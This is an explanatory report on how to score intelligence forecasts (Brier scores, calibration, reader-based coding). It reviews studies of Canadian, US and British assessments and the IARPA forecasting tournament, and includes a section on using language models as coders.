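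Analysts can also record a number privately and publish only the word, as the Canadian unit did. Its internal drafts carried a figure from a nine-step scale next to each forecast, for instance 1 out of 10 for "very unlikely". The number captures what the analysts meant only if they write it down at the time. *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* (Lehner, Michelson and Adelman, 2010) cites research by Tetlock in which political experts' memories of their own forecasts drifted 10 to 15 points toward what had happened. An expert who had said 60 percent would probably remember at least 70 if the event occurred, and perhaps 50 if it did not.

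The MITRE team had no private numbers, so it used readers. At least three people with experience in intelligence or policy read each document and wrote down the probability that it conveyed for each event, setting aside their own opinions. The team averaged their answers. Five readers of the Iraq estimate answered 70, 75, 80, 85 and 85 percent for the judgment that outside actors would not be a major driver of violence, so they understood the sentence in a fairly similar way. Three readers of a judgment about whether Turkey would eliminate a Kurdish safe haven in northern Iraq answered 30, 50 and 70 percent. A spread that wide shows that readers learned very little from the sentence.

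The three regular readers all rated 201 of the events, and their agreement on those was 0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect. One reader averaged 71 percent over all the events and another 62 percent, so with only one reader, the result would have depended on who it was. Friedman and Zeckhauser consider the method too laborious for routine use, but it suits a sample of old estimates. It is also the best available answer to Smith's point about Cuba, because the readers see the whole document.

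Without assigning numbers to the words, an auditor can also group the estimates by probability word and count how often the events in each group happened. This shows whether "very likely" events occur more often than "likely" ones, though it gives no overall score.

### Deciding what happened

It is easy to tell whether an estimate came true only when it names an event and a date. Friedman and Zeckhauser use the example of an analyst who writes that Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, will "likely" fall from power "soon". If Assad had left two years later, reasonable people could have disagreed about whether the forecast was right. A deadline of 31 December 2015 would have prevented that disagreement. Assad fell in December 2024, so a forecast with that deadline would have been wrong.

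In the MITRE study, subject experts or professional researchers who never saw the original documents checked the outcomes. They received each event as a statement in the past tense, with no hint of whether the authors had expected it, and marked it true, probably true, probably false, false or "I don't know". This mattered because someone who knows that an agency called an event "almost certain" may look harder for signs that it occurred.

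When two raters both reached a verdict, they agreed 79 percent of the time. From this, Lehner and colleagues calculate that each rater was right about 88 percent of the time. Random rating errors pull every observed frequency toward 50 percent, which makes forecasters look worse than they are. If 75 percent of a group of events happened and the raters are 90 percent accurate, they will report that about 70 percent happened. An auditor who knows the raters' error rate can correct for this. When the MITRE team did so, its results hardly changed.

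The team dropped 50 of the 237 events because they never received a usable outcome. Mandel and Barnes could clearly determine the outcome of about 80 percent of the forecasts that carried a number. As a check, they added the unclear cases back, scoring the outcome as 0.25 if the evidence leaned against the event, 0.75 if it leaned toward it and 0.5 if nobody could tell. The Brier score, where lower is better, rose only from 0.074 to 0.090. This is a mild test, since a harsh one would count every unclear case against the analysts.

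The rule for handling unclear judgments can determine an audit's score when they are as common as in the 2015 review that Riehle cites (45 percent). If 87 percent of the clear judgments are right but only half of the unclear ones are, the true accuracy rate is about 70 percent. An audit should therefore always publish the share of unclear judgments next to the score.

### The Brier score and its parts

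The Brier score is the average of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. An estimate of 70 percent scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Suppose an auditor reviews ten estimates, four worded "likely", four "unlikely" and two "very likely", and codes these words as 0.75, 0.25 and 0.9.

| Stated probability | Estimates | Events that happened | Sum of squared gaps |
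|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 2 | 0.02 |
| All | 10 | 6 | 1.52 |

Dividing 1.52 by ten gives a Brier score of 0.152. That number mixes the analysts' skill with the difficulty of the questions, so statisticians split it up:

Brier score = outcome variance − discrimination + calibration error

- Outcome variance is b × (1 − b), where b is the share of all the events that happened. Six out of ten happened, so it is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. This is what the analysts would have scored by saying 60 percent every time.
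- Discrimination measures how far the groups differ from that overall share. Events happened 75 percent of the time in one group, 25 percent in another and 100 percent in the last. The squared distances from 60 percent, weighted by the size of each group, average 0.09. The analysts subtract this from their score because they could tell likely events from unlikely ones.
- Calibration error is the weighted average squared gap between the stated probability and the observed share in each group. It is zero for the first two groups. The events in the last group happened every time and the analysts had said 90 percent, which adds 0.002.

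So 0.24 − 0.09 + 0.002 = 0.152.

Coding "likely" as 0.65 instead of 0.75 changes the score only to 0.156, so the result depends little on a choice by the auditor that may seem arbitrary. The events in each group and their outcomes are the same, so outcome variance and discrimination don't change, and calibration error rises from 0.002 to 0.006. Using the midpoints of ODNI's ranges for all three words gives a score of 0.158.

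The number used to stand for "likely" matters more if the audit tests whether analysts are too confident. At 0.75 the "likely" group is perfectly calibrated, while at 0.65 the same analysts look too cautious. The auditor can avoid the problem by checking whether the share of "likely" judgments that came true falls within the official range for the word. Here it does, since the share is three out of four, or 75 percent, and the range is 55 to 80 percent.

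Chance affects the score much more than the numbers assigned to the words do. If one of the two "very likely" events had not happened, the score would have been 0.232, a change 20 times as large as the one from recoding "likely". The ten estimates here illustrate the arithmetic, but they are far too few to judge an agency. Even if a perfectly calibrated agency made 100 estimates at 70 percent, the share of events that happened could easily be anywhere from about 61 to 79 percent by chance.

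A simple count of hits treats "likely" and "almost certain" as equally good when the event happens, so analysts lose nothing by exaggerating. The Brier score, on which lower is better, encourages them to state what they believe. An analyst who thinks an event is 70 percent likely can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so, and 0.25 by saying either 50 or 90 percent. Friedman and Zeckhauser also describe a logarithmic score, which takes the logarithm of the probability that the analyst gave to whatever happened. It also encourages analysts to state what they believe, but it penalizes confident errors much more severely. An analyst who calls an event impossible receives a score of minus infinity if it happens. That may be too harsh for an agency whose words stand only for ranges of probability.

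### Easy questions and hard ones

The best forecast for a coin toss is 50 percent, which earns a Brier score of 0.25. The best forecast for whether the top card of a shuffled deck is an ace is one in 13, which earns about 0.071 on average (Friedman and Zeckhauser print 0.077, which is the probability of an ace). The card forecaster scores better only because aces are rare, just as a heart surgeon's patients die more often than an orthopedist's for reasons that have little to do with skill.

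An agency that covers stable countries will therefore tend to score better than one that covers civil wars. Friedman and Zeckhauser suggest comparing only teams that work on similar subjects, or having independent raters sort questions by predictability beforehand and weighting the scores accordingly.

The auditor can also compare the analysts' score with a benchmark, which is what a simple rule would have scored on the same questions. One such rule is to always give the base rate for that kind of event. In the ten-estimate example, always saying 60 percent scores 0.24 and the analysts scored 0.152, so their error was about 37 percent lower. The card forecaster does no better than the simple rule, because in that case the rule is already the best possible forecast. In a real audit the base rate should come from earlier years, since nobody knew in advance that six of the ten events would happen.

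A benchmark also answers much of Smith's complaint about easy calls. An agency gains nothing by predicting that a stable government will survive the year if the simple rule makes the same prediction. For political estimates, the obvious rule is that things will stay as they are. If Smith had compared the Soviet estimates with that rule, the comparison would have shown how much their many sound judgments were worth.

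Published estimates are harder to benchmark because their authors choose the questions, and the MITRE study shows how much this matters. Its readers inferred an average probability of 74 percent for events that happened and 52 percent for events that did not. The average distance between probability and outcome was 0.36, compared with 0.5 for saying 50 percent every time. Despite these seemingly poor results, the documents were reasonably well calibrated, with an average gap of 11 points between the probabilities and the shares of events that happened.

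Lehner and colleagues attribute the contradiction to what authors choose to write about. Authors skip obvious forecasts because space is short, and they tend to describe events they expect to happen. As a result, 61 percent of the resolved forecasts carried probabilities between 70 and 90 percent. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an average distance of about 0.37 on questions whose probabilities are all near 75 percent, and could show almost no discrimination. Lehner and colleagues therefore trust calibration for published documents and would use the other measures only when several sources answer the same questions.

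Good calibration helps readers interpret an agency's words, but analysts can achieve it without much skill, which limits what an audit of old estimates can show. Friedman and Zeckhauser give the example of a forecaster who predicts a 10 percent chance of rain every day in a place where it rains one day in ten.

The team also tested whether readers' knowledge of the outcomes had made the forecasts look more accurate. They read 11 of the documents years afterward, but they read three Stratfor forecasts for 2011 early that year. The 2011 forecasts were about as well calibrated as the others and separated events from non-events better, so there was no sign that hindsight had inflated the results. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because only 52 of the resolved forecasts were read in advance.

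In their 2010 paper, Lehner and colleagues recommend an ordinary critical review when a single important forecast fails, because a score gives almost no information about one case.

### Using language models as coders

Most of the work in an audit is reading, and language models can now do much of it. In 2026, someone publishing as davegoldblatt used Claude and ChatGPT to extract and score 2,218 testable claims from 474 newsletter posts by Gary Marcus, a prominent AI skeptic. This is close to what an auditor would do with old intelligence estimates. But two models that agree may both be making the same mistake, so an agency would also need to compare their verdicts with human ones.

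Tests on narrower tasks give error rates. *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 5 to find news sentences that cite the odds on prediction markets, where people bet on future events. Two human coders, who did not see the model's labels, checked a sample of 303 items. They confirmed about 98 percent of the sentences the model had flagged as citing odds, and 96 to 98 percent of its matches between a sentence and a particular market. These figures measure false alarms but not how many sentences the model missed. Misses could matter more for an audit, especially if a model tends to overlook assumptions in subordinate clauses.

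Models can also check outcomes. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had three copies of Gemini 3 Pro search the web and resolve 1,499 forecasting questions, with Claude Opus 4.5 as a tiebreaker. A human forecaster then independently resolved 100 of the questions and found four errors, from which the team estimates an error rate of 4.9 percent, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 9.8 percent.

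That is better than the 12 percent error rate implied for MITRE's human raters, but the models had a far easier task. Other models had written the questions so that someone could resolve them, and filters had cut 14,073 drafts to 1,499. The models were also less likely than the human to rule that a question had no answer. They annulled only five of the 1,499, while the human annulled three of the 100. Failing to annul such questions is worse for an audit than random error, because the MITRE formula cannot correct for it and old estimates contain many more unanswerable statements than a filtered set of questions does.

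Models have more trouble with claims in ordinary prose. *Frontier LLMs disagree on 67% of real-world fact-checks*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, reports a test in which five model setups labeled real claims "True", "Mostly True", "Misleading" or "False". Their labels were not unanimous on 67 percent of the claims. The figure overstates the conflict, since one "True" among four "Mostly True" labels counts as disagreement, and three of the five setups could not search the web. Even so, an auditor should not rely on a single model chosen for convenience.

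Models could sensibly do the first pass while people check a random sample. The human check took Bosse and colleagues an average of 13 minutes per question, so 100 questions would take about 22 hours. At that speed, one person could check all of Smith's 25,000 judgments in less than three working years, although intelligence prose would surely take longer.

Models are least suited to turning words into numbers. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024) found that most of the models it tested ranked uncertainty words as people do, and that they often matched the average human reading better than individual people did. But *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* cites research showing that what a model already believes about a statement distorts the number it gives. A model that learned in training how a crisis ended might read "likely" as 85 percent if the event happened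 and 60 percent if it did not, which would make the forecasters look better than they were. An auditor could prevent this by showing the model only the probability word, but the model would then lose the surrounding text, which contained the whole judgment in the Cuban estimate.

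## How accurate have intelligence forecasts been when someone counted?

Researchers have scored only a few sets of real intelligence forecasts, and the results range from excellent to poor. Analysts in one Canadian government office put 94 percent of their forecasts on the right side of 50 percent. Another team scored 99 forecasts from restricted US reports and found them no more accurate than answering "50 percent" to every question. The two studies differed in too many ways to prove that Canadian analysts are better than American ones.

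### The Canadian division that kept its numbers

Alan Barnes ran the Middle East and Africa division of the Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, which writes assessments for Canada's Privy Council Office and other senior officials. Following Kent's lead, he gave the analysts a fixed list of probability terms, each with a number attached, though officials saw only the words. The behavioral scientist David Mandel reports in *Canadian Perspectives* (2009) that analysts had to settle on a number first and then choose the matching words.

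Mandel later wrote in the magazine Policy Options that the numbers helped analysts remember what their words were supposed to mean. The numbers also made the forecasts easy to score. When the two men met, Barnes was already recording how events turned out, and Mandel offered to do the statistics. No scandal or failure prompted the work, which is unusual for such reviews. Their first results covered 649 forecasts from 51 memoranda written between March 2005 and October 2006. Barnes and Mandel could establish the outcome of 580, and the calibration error was only 0.014.

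By 2014 Mandel and Barnes had extended the period to December 2011 and scored 1,514 forecasts by 15 analysts. Two experts from outside the division determined the outcomes. They worked on separate batches, except for 50 forecasts that both checked, and they agreed on 90 percent of those.

The analysts' forecasts had a Brier score of 0.074. Always forecasting the share of events that happened would have scored 0.240, so the analysts' error was about 69 percent lower. Almost all of this advantage came from discrimination, the ability to distinguish events from non-events, which was 0.182. Senior analysts did this better than junior ones. The analysts also made few forecasts between 40 and 60 percent, the range that helps a policymaker least.

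If anything, the analysts were too cautious. On average, their probabilities were 7.6 points closer to 50 percent than the outcomes justified, and the gap was wider for forecasts that expert coders rated as harder or more important. Mandel and Barnes suspect that analysts hedge more when a mistake would be more serious, because they have to defend their judgments to managers and policymakers.

Mandel and Barnes also tested a correction that would have changed the division's 75 percent forecasts to 90 percent and its 90 percent forecasts to 100 percent, with matching changes below 50 percent. This would have reduced the typical gap between stated probability and observed frequency from about 13 points to about 5. But they tested the rule on the same forecasts they used to fit it, and it turns every "almost certain" into a certainty. An office that adopted it could not express the remaining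 doubt, and its rare misses would be far more embarrassing.

The score of 0.074 covers 1,514 of the 2,315 unconditional forecasts in the reports. Adding the forecasts with ambiguous outcomes raised it only to 0.090. Another group, 16 percent of the unconditional forecasts, had no number because the analysts had used words such as "could" or "might". Mandel and Barnes assumed that readers take such words to mean a 50 percent chance, scored them that way, and obtained 0.097. With both groups included and a score of 0.25 for every "could" and "might", the overall score would still be only about 0.12.

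Vague wording was a bigger problem in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017), which examined 3,622 forecasts. Of these, 1,609, or 44 percent, were too imprecise to translate into numbers. That share is close to the 45 percent that US graders called "unclear" in the 2015 review of naval intelligence. The remaining 2,013 forecasts showed very good calibration and discrimination, but were again too cautious.

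Mandel and Barnes then assigned 50 percent to all 1,609 uncodable forecasts and still found that the full set did much better than several guessing strategies. The advantage must have shrunk a good deal, though. If the codable forecasts had scored 0.074, as in the earlier study, the full set would score about 0.15.

*Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reviews roughly ten years of this research. Mandel and Irwin found that forecasts were highly accurate and too cautious, whether or not the analysts had assigned numbers themselves, but that accuracy drops substantially if readers interpret the probability words in their own way. Officials who received the division's reports had only the words, so they probably got less accurate forecasts than the analysts had in mind. Mandel and Irwin recommend that agencies print the numbers.

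### Public documents and two American estimates

Lehner and colleagues at MITRE found in 2010 that analysts were a little overconfident, though the researchers had expected them to greatly overrate their own accuracy. The team had no private numerical estimates from the analysts, so it relied on readers to interpret the forecasts' wording. It could score 144 forecasts from ten documents, including the key judgments of two NIEs. Readers understood 34 of these as meaning about 80 percent, and 28 of the 34 events happened. Of the 15 forecasts understood as about 60 percent, 7 came true. Events happened slightly less often than the wording suggested at six of the seven probability levels that had enough cases to check.

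Readers gave a probability of 100 percent to only about 3 percent of the forecasts in these documents, whereas the Canadian analysts had stated complete certainty in more than a quarter of their first set of forecasts. Either the Canadians had easier questions, or published prose conveys less certainty than its writers feel.

In 2012 Lehner and colleagues published separate figures for each of what were now 14 documents. The two NIEs turned out very differently:

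- **Global terrorism (2006).** On average, readers took the estimate to give its events a 73 percent chance. Of the 37 events with a known outcome, 78 percent happened. The average distance between probability and outcome was 0.285.
- **Iraq's stability (2007).** Readers took the average chance to be 60 percent, but only 46 percent of 26 events happened. The average distance was 0.486, when saying 50 percent every time would have earned 0.5.

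The Iraq estimate gave its readers almost no help in predicting what would happen. Readers inferred an average probability of 62 percent for the events that occurred and 58 percent for those that did not. This was a bad result on a subject of great importance to US policy, but it comes from 26 events in one country at war. Private forecasts varied just as widely. Stratfor's 2011 forecasts had an average distance of 0.099 for Sudan and 0.625 for Iran and Iraq, and the second result is worse than assigning 50 percent to every event.

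### Restricted reports against a prediction market

Declassified key judgments and commercial forecasts are a small part of what analysts write. For *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (2018), Stastny and Lehner gained access to 41 restricted reports from October 2012 to May 2014, covering more than 30 regions. Analysts from several agencies had agreed on each report, and the agencies regarded the reports as high-quality work.

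Stastny and Lehner compared these reports with the intelligence community's internal prediction market. Its participants, several hundred of whom were regular users, traded shares in possible events using points instead of money, and the price of a share served as the group's estimate of the event's probability. Stastny and Lehner turned passages from the reports into 99 questions and posted them on the market. Five experienced analysts who had not written the reports read them and recorded the probability that each report implied, with one to four analysts per question.

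The market was more accurate, with an average distance from the outcome of 0.302, compared with 0.416 for the reports as the readers understood them. Both sets of forecasts overstated how much would happen. Only 18 of the 99 events occurred. Readers thought the reports gave 29 events more than a 60 percent chance, and 11 of those happened. The market gave 21 events more than a 60 percent chance, and 10 of those happened.

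The researchers' narrow wording of the questions may explain part of the overstatement, but it cannot be the main cause. A report might warn of "widespread" violence, while a question that someone can resolve needs a threshold, such as 100 deaths within a week. The specific event is less likely than the vague one, so a reader who applies the report's probability to it will overestimate it. However, 28 of the questions kept the reports' loose wording, and the readers' error was almost the same on these as on the precise ones (0.427 against 0.412).

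The market also had fresher information, because the questions went up between 13 and 237 days after publication. If that explained the market's advantage, the advantage should have grown with the delay, but it shrank from 0.170 for the shortest delays to 0.017 for the longest. When the readers gave a second estimate that updated the report's forecast for later events, their error fell only to 0.394.

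Analysts did learn from reading the reports. In 37 cases an analyst read a report and moved away from its forecast, and in 32 of those the new opinion was more accurate. One analyst began at 60 percent, judged that the report implied 75 percent, and then lowered the estimate to 25 percent. These analysts apparently found the report's account of a situation more useful than its conclusion. With only 37 cases this finding is tentative, but scoring the forecasts alone would miss the value of the rest of the report.

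### Mandel's objection

Mandel doubted that the study had measured the reports at all. In *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market* (2019), Mandel pointed out that the readers had given their own forecast for each question just before they interpreted the report. People cannot easily put aside a number they have just written down, and the correlation between the two sets of answers was 0.52. Mandel also calculated Brier scores for each set of forecasts:

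| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Readers' own, after reading the report | 0.150 |
| Prediction market | 0.188 |
| Readers' own, before reading the report | 0.194 |
| Reports, as readers interpreted them | 0.252 |

Five people working alone had matched a market with hundreds of regular participants. In Mandel's view, the study had effectively compared the market with five other analysts, whose own accuracy ranged from 0.145 to 0.362, so the reports would have scored better or worse with different readers. The market also had an advantage because its participants choose their questions, learn how their forecasts turned out, and volunteered for a task that probably appeals to good forecasters.

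None of these scores is impressive. Always saying 50 percent would score 0.25, about the same as the reports. Someone who knew that 18 of the 99 events would happen and said 18 percent every time would have scored about 0.15, as good as the best result in the table. The comparison is rough because nobody had that figure in advance and Mandel's averages count each reader's answer separately. Still, most of the forecasters would have scored better by expecting fewer events to happen.

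Lehner and Stastny (2019), in *A response to Mandel's (2019) commentary on Stastny and Lehner (2018)*, replied that the correlation proved little. If someone predicts Toronto's monthly temperatures and then copies the forecast from a weather site, the two lists will agree closely because summer is warmer than winter, even if the forecast is copied exactly. To separate this kind of agreement from the influence of readers' own opinions, they compared each reader's interpretations with the opinions of other readers, which could not have influenced them. That correlation averaged 0.26, compared with 0.43 between a reader's interpretations and the same reader's opinions. From the difference, they estimate that readers' own views account for about 12 percent of the variation in the probabilities they assigned to the reports.

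Leakage alone cannot explain the reports' poor score. The readers' own forecasts were more accurate than the ones they attributed to the reports, so any leakage of their opinions should, on average, have made the reports' numbers more accurate. Mandel offers another explanation, that readers who tried to suppress their own views added random error. The study cannot rule this out, because no reader interpreted the same report twice.

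Lehner and Stastny also argue that a report has no correct probability apart from what readers understand. An author who wrote "fair chance" may have had no number in mind. Two or more people read the report for 83 of the questions, and on 22 of these their answers were at least 50 points apart. This defense is persuasive for a policymaker, since a forecast is of little use if readers cannot agree on what it means. But an agency that wants to improve also needs to know whether its analysts judge events badly or only write badly, and the study does not separate the two. If they judge badly, the agency should change how they forecast. If they only write badly, printing the numbers might be enough.

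### Why the scores differ

All these studies report calibration error. It averages the squared gaps between forecast probabilities and how often the events happened, so an error of 0.016 means a typical gap of about 13 percentage points, and 0.097 means about 31.

| Forecasts | Number scored | Source of the probabilities | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian division, 2005–2011 | 1,514 | The analysts | 0.016 |
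| Fourteen public documents | 187 | Outside readers | 0.018 |
| US prediction market | 99 | Market participants | 0.047 |
| Restricted US reports | 99 | Outside readers | 0.097 |

The use of outside readers probably explains part of the gap, because the Canadian analysts knew what they meant and the readers of the US reports had to guess. It does not explain all of it, since the 14 public documents also depended on readers and were almost as well calibrated as the Canadian forecasts.

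The time horizon matters more when the Canadian forecasts are compared with older research. Tetlock's long study of political experts found them overconfident, and the best experts' forecasts explained only about 20 percent of the variation in outcomes, against 76 percent for the Canadian analysts. In *Judging political judgment*, Tetlock and Mellers (2014) warned against "apple-orange comparisons". Tetlock's experts answered anonymously and did worst on long-range forecasts, which often looked five or more years ahead. The Canadians had to answer for their work, and 96 percent of their forecasts covered less than a year. In a government-sponsored forecasting tournament with similar time frames, the best teams run by Tetlock and Mellers scored about as well as the Canadians. A short horizon does not explain the US result, because most of the market's questions also ran for several months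 to a year.

The difficulty of the questions is harder to assess. Tetlock and Mellers note that more than half of the Canadian forecasts earned a Brier score of 0 or 0.01, so the analysts answered many questions almost perfectly. Experts rated 55 percent of the questions as "harder", but only after the fact, and Tetlock and Mellers ask, "Harder than what?" Their example is a question about whether Chinese and Japanese forces will clash fatally in the East China Sea by a certain date. A rater who knows that no clash occurred may call the question easy, although one nervous junior officer could have changed the outcome.

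Mandel and Barnes tested whether easy questions explained the good results in their 2017 study. Key judgments, which cover the most important conclusions, were as accurate as the other forecasts. Forecasts at 5 percent or below and 95 percent or above, which should be the easy ones, distinguished events from non-events less well than the rest. The good results therefore did not depend on safe predictions. But both tests compare forecasts within the Canadian reports, so they cannot show whether Canada's questions were easier than those of the United States.

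Stastny and Lehner's questions may have been harder than the Canadian ones. Stastny and Lehner found their questions particularly challenging, though they saw no obvious explanation for the poor calibration. The two sets of questions were also chosen differently. The Canadian researchers scored whatever the analysts had chosen to predict, including many statements that something would not happen. Stastny and Lehner picked out passages that could become questions for a prediction market, and most of the events they asked about never occurred. An agency's score can therefore depend on whether its analysts or its auditors choose the questions.

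The Canadian result also rests largely on one office, whose manager, Barnes, had trained it to use words consistently. The US reports needed the agreement of several agencies, and they predate the probability scale in ODNI's 2015 directive, so readers might agree more about a US report written today. A related study, *A quantitative assessment of the quality of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel, Barnes and Richards, 2014), included forecasts from interdepartmental committee reports among its 1,422 and again found high quality and too much caution. Mandel and Barnes published the probability, outcome and rated difficulty of every forecast, so others can examine the Canadian record more closely.

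Few other agencies could supply such a record. Two serving British officers, Hetherington and Dear, wrote in *Assessing Assessments*, an article in the Royal Air Force's journal, that the British military had no way to count how often its analysts were right. They also criticized the official terrorism threat level, which then stood at "severe", meaning that an attack was "highly likely". The defense ministry's scale defined "highly likely" as 75 to 85 percent, but the public warning had no time limit. If it referred to the next 24 hours, Britain had faced at least a 75 percent chance of an attack every day for about two years, which was plainly false.

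Mandel proposes a simpler experiment than the one with the 41 reports. An agency would give the same questions to the market and to analysts working in their usual way. Some analysts would answer in the official probability terms and others in numbers, so the agency could see how much accuracy the official terms lose. Mandel says the main obstacle is that agencies rarely allow such tests.

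## Does keeping score make forecasts better?

Scores can improve forecasts by helping forecasters learn from past results, helping managers choose better people and methods, and revealing biases to correct in new forecasts. In randomized experiments, brief training and teamwork modestly improved accuracy. The evidence that scoring improves an agency's forecasts is much weaker, because none of the studies compared an agency that kept score with one that did not. Scoring can also backfire if analysts respond by picking easier questions or writing judgments that nobody can check.

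### Learning from other people's mistakes

Between 2015 and 2023, Friedman surveyed 1,894 officials at four military colleges in North America and Europe (*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, 2025). The officials, most of them officers, came from more than forty NATO allies and partners. Each official read 30 to 40 statements and gave the chance that each was true, for a total of 63,130 judgments. Most statements were about current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defense than the rest of the world combined.

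The officials were far too sure of themselves. Statements they considered 90 percent likely were true 57 percent of the time, and those they considered 10 percent likely were true 32 percent of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and 68 percent of them would have done better by answering "50 percent" to every question. They generally gave true statements higher probabilities than false ones, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit of this knowledge.

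Friedman then tested a remedy. Before the survey, 689 randomly chosen officials read a two-minute explanation of how overconfident earlier participants had been. They scored 0.274 on average, against 0.291 for 643 officials who did not read it. The improvement was a quarter of a standard deviation, which is a lot for two minutes of reading, and 91 percent of it came from greater caution. The average official who had read the explanation still did worse than someone who always said 50 percent.

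The officials read about other people's results, so the experiment is evidence for showing newcomers the group's record, but it does not test whether people improve when they see their own scores. Each official took only one survey, so the effect may have faded within days. Quick survey answers also differ from estimates that analysts draft and managers review over weeks.

The surveys also showed that people tended to overestimate the chances of whichever claim they were asked about. Friedman asked some officials for the chances that the militant group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and asked others the reverse. The two average answers should add up to 100 percent at most, but across 280 such pairs they added up to 110 percent. Friedman suggests that analysts assess several explanations at once. In 2002, for instance, they could have estimated the chances that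 Iraq's aluminum tubes were for centrifuges, for rockets or for something else.

Training people to be less certain helps only if they are too certain to begin with. In *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, Kelly and Mandel gave 70 Canadian analysts a commercial course lasting three to four hours, with repeated tests and feedback. The analysts answered questions about the populations of large cities before and after the course. In one task, they gave ranges that they were 90 percent sure contained the true figure. Their ranges were much too narrow at first, and the course helped. In the other task, they judged statements true or false and said how sure they were. They started out too cautious on this task, and the course made them even more cautious.

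The study had no control group, but practice alone is unlikely to have improved the same people's calibration on one task and worsened it on the other. The course seems to have lowered their confidence on both tasks. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* similarly criticizes the agencies' own training, which warns analysts about overconfidence and almost never about underconfidence. The Canadian division that Mandel and Barnes studied was too cautious in its written forecasts, so Friedman's two-minute explanation would probably have made those forecasts worse. An agency has to measure its analysts' bias in their actual work before it can know whether to raise or lower their confidence.

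### The nuclear estimates of 1957 to 1966

The best evidence that an agency can learn from its errors comes from the early Cold War. Miller (2021), in *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, scored close to 200 judgments in US estimates about whether other countries intended to acquire nuclear weapons. Almost 80 percent were correct, but slightly more than half of the errors came from the first two years, which supplied only about a fifth of the judgments. The *Online Appendix for "Learning to Predict Proliferation"* gives these figures:

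| Judgments that proved correct | 1957–1958 | 1960–1966 |
|---|---|---|
| Country would seek nuclear weapons | 44% of 32 | 84% of 51 |
| Country would not seek them | 64% of 11 | 88% of 105 |
| Event described as certain to happen | 43% of 14 | 94% of 31 |

In the 1950s the analysts repeatedly and wrongly judged that seven countries, including Canada, Japan and Sweden, wanted nuclear weapons. Their predictions later improved in both respects: they became less likely to suspect countries that did not want the bomb and less likely to miss countries that did. Predicting less proliferation everywhere would have reduced the first error but increased the second.

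Miller concludes that the agencies learned from their early failures, and tests several other explanations for the improvement. Accuracy had already jumped by 1960, before President Kennedy took office in 1961 and gave nuclear proliferation a higher priority. The Corona spy satellites began flying in 1959, but they concentrated on countries such as China and India, while the estimates improved most for allies. The board that oversaw the estimates lost five of its 13 members between 1957 and 1958, but its original membership had no net change during the much larger improvement that followed. Vaguer language doesn't explain the improvement either, because about a quarter of the analysts' judgments were too vague to score in 1957 and 1958, and the share was slightly lower in the 1960s.

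These checks make learning the most plausible explanation, though Miller acknowledges that the statistical comparison does not establish a cause. It is less clear what the analysts learned from. Their estimates normally looked ten years ahead, so hardly any forecast from 1957 had come due by 1960, and the agencies' validity studies at the time gave no scores. The improvement was greatest for countries marked as intelligence targets in 1958, where the Brier score fell from 0.520 to 0.065. Always giving the base rate for the period would have scored about 0.23 in the later years. This pattern is stronger evidence that the agencies found out more about the countries they had misjudged than that analysts became better at handling probabilities. The case shows that an agency can improve quickly, even without a score, on a subject it revisits every year or two.

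### The forecasting tournament

From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence agencies, ran a tournament in which five university-based groups forecast hundreds of events. The questions resembled those that analysts face, such as whether North Korea would conduct another nuclear test by a certain date. IARPA scored the groups with the Brier score, and after two years it funded only the leader, the Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock and Mellers helped to run. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that the project's best method of combining forecasts was on the right side of 50 percent for 86.2 percent of daily forecasts, and that it beat the simple average of untrained volunteers working alone by 60 percent.

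The project also ran experiments on its volunteers, randomly assigning them to work alone or in online teams of about 15, and to receive or not receive an hour of training in probability. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, analyzed 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people over three years. They compared how sure forecasters were of the outcomes they favored with how often those outcomes happened.

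| Group | Favored outcome happened | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 60.7% | 4.3 points |
| Alone, trained | 61.5% | 2.0 points |
| Team, no training | 62.9% | 2.8 points |
| Team, trained | 63.6% | 0.7 points |

An hour of training halved the overconfidence of people working alone, and the benefit lasted through the tournament year. Teamwork mainly made forecasts more accurate. The gains in accuracy were small in absolute terms, but the volunteers were already good and IARPA had excluded questions that looked easy. Mellers, McCoy and colleagues (2023) report in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* that training improved accuracy by 6 to 11 percent each year and that teams beat people working alone in all four years.

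Some researchers dispute what these gains mean. *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting* reanalyzed the data from *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, by Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, using a model that infers each person's underlying ability from their forecasts. Its results did not match the original conclusion that training and teams had improved people's ability. The randomized groups still scored differently, so the dispute may not matter to an agency that only wants better forecasts. But if training changed how people answered and not their ability, the benefit may not carry over to work with other rules.

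The tournament provides limited evidence about whether feedback improves forecasts, because it had no unscored group for comparison. Volunteers in all four groups saw their Brier scores, and the project ranked them on leaderboards. Forecasters became better calibrated during each tournament year, but those with three years of experience were about as well calibrated as those with one. They may have had little room to improve, since their average overconfidence was only about two points.

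Scores were more clearly useful for finding good forecasters. According to Good Authority's *Does anyone make accurate geopolitical predictions*, some volunteers did very well over two years while others did about as well as guessing, and individual results were surprisingly consistent. Each year the project put the best 2 percent, whom it called "superforecasters", into teams of their own. Mellers and colleagues later estimated that more than half of the gain from training, teamwork and these elite teams came from reducing random error, which surprised them because they had designed the training to remove biases.

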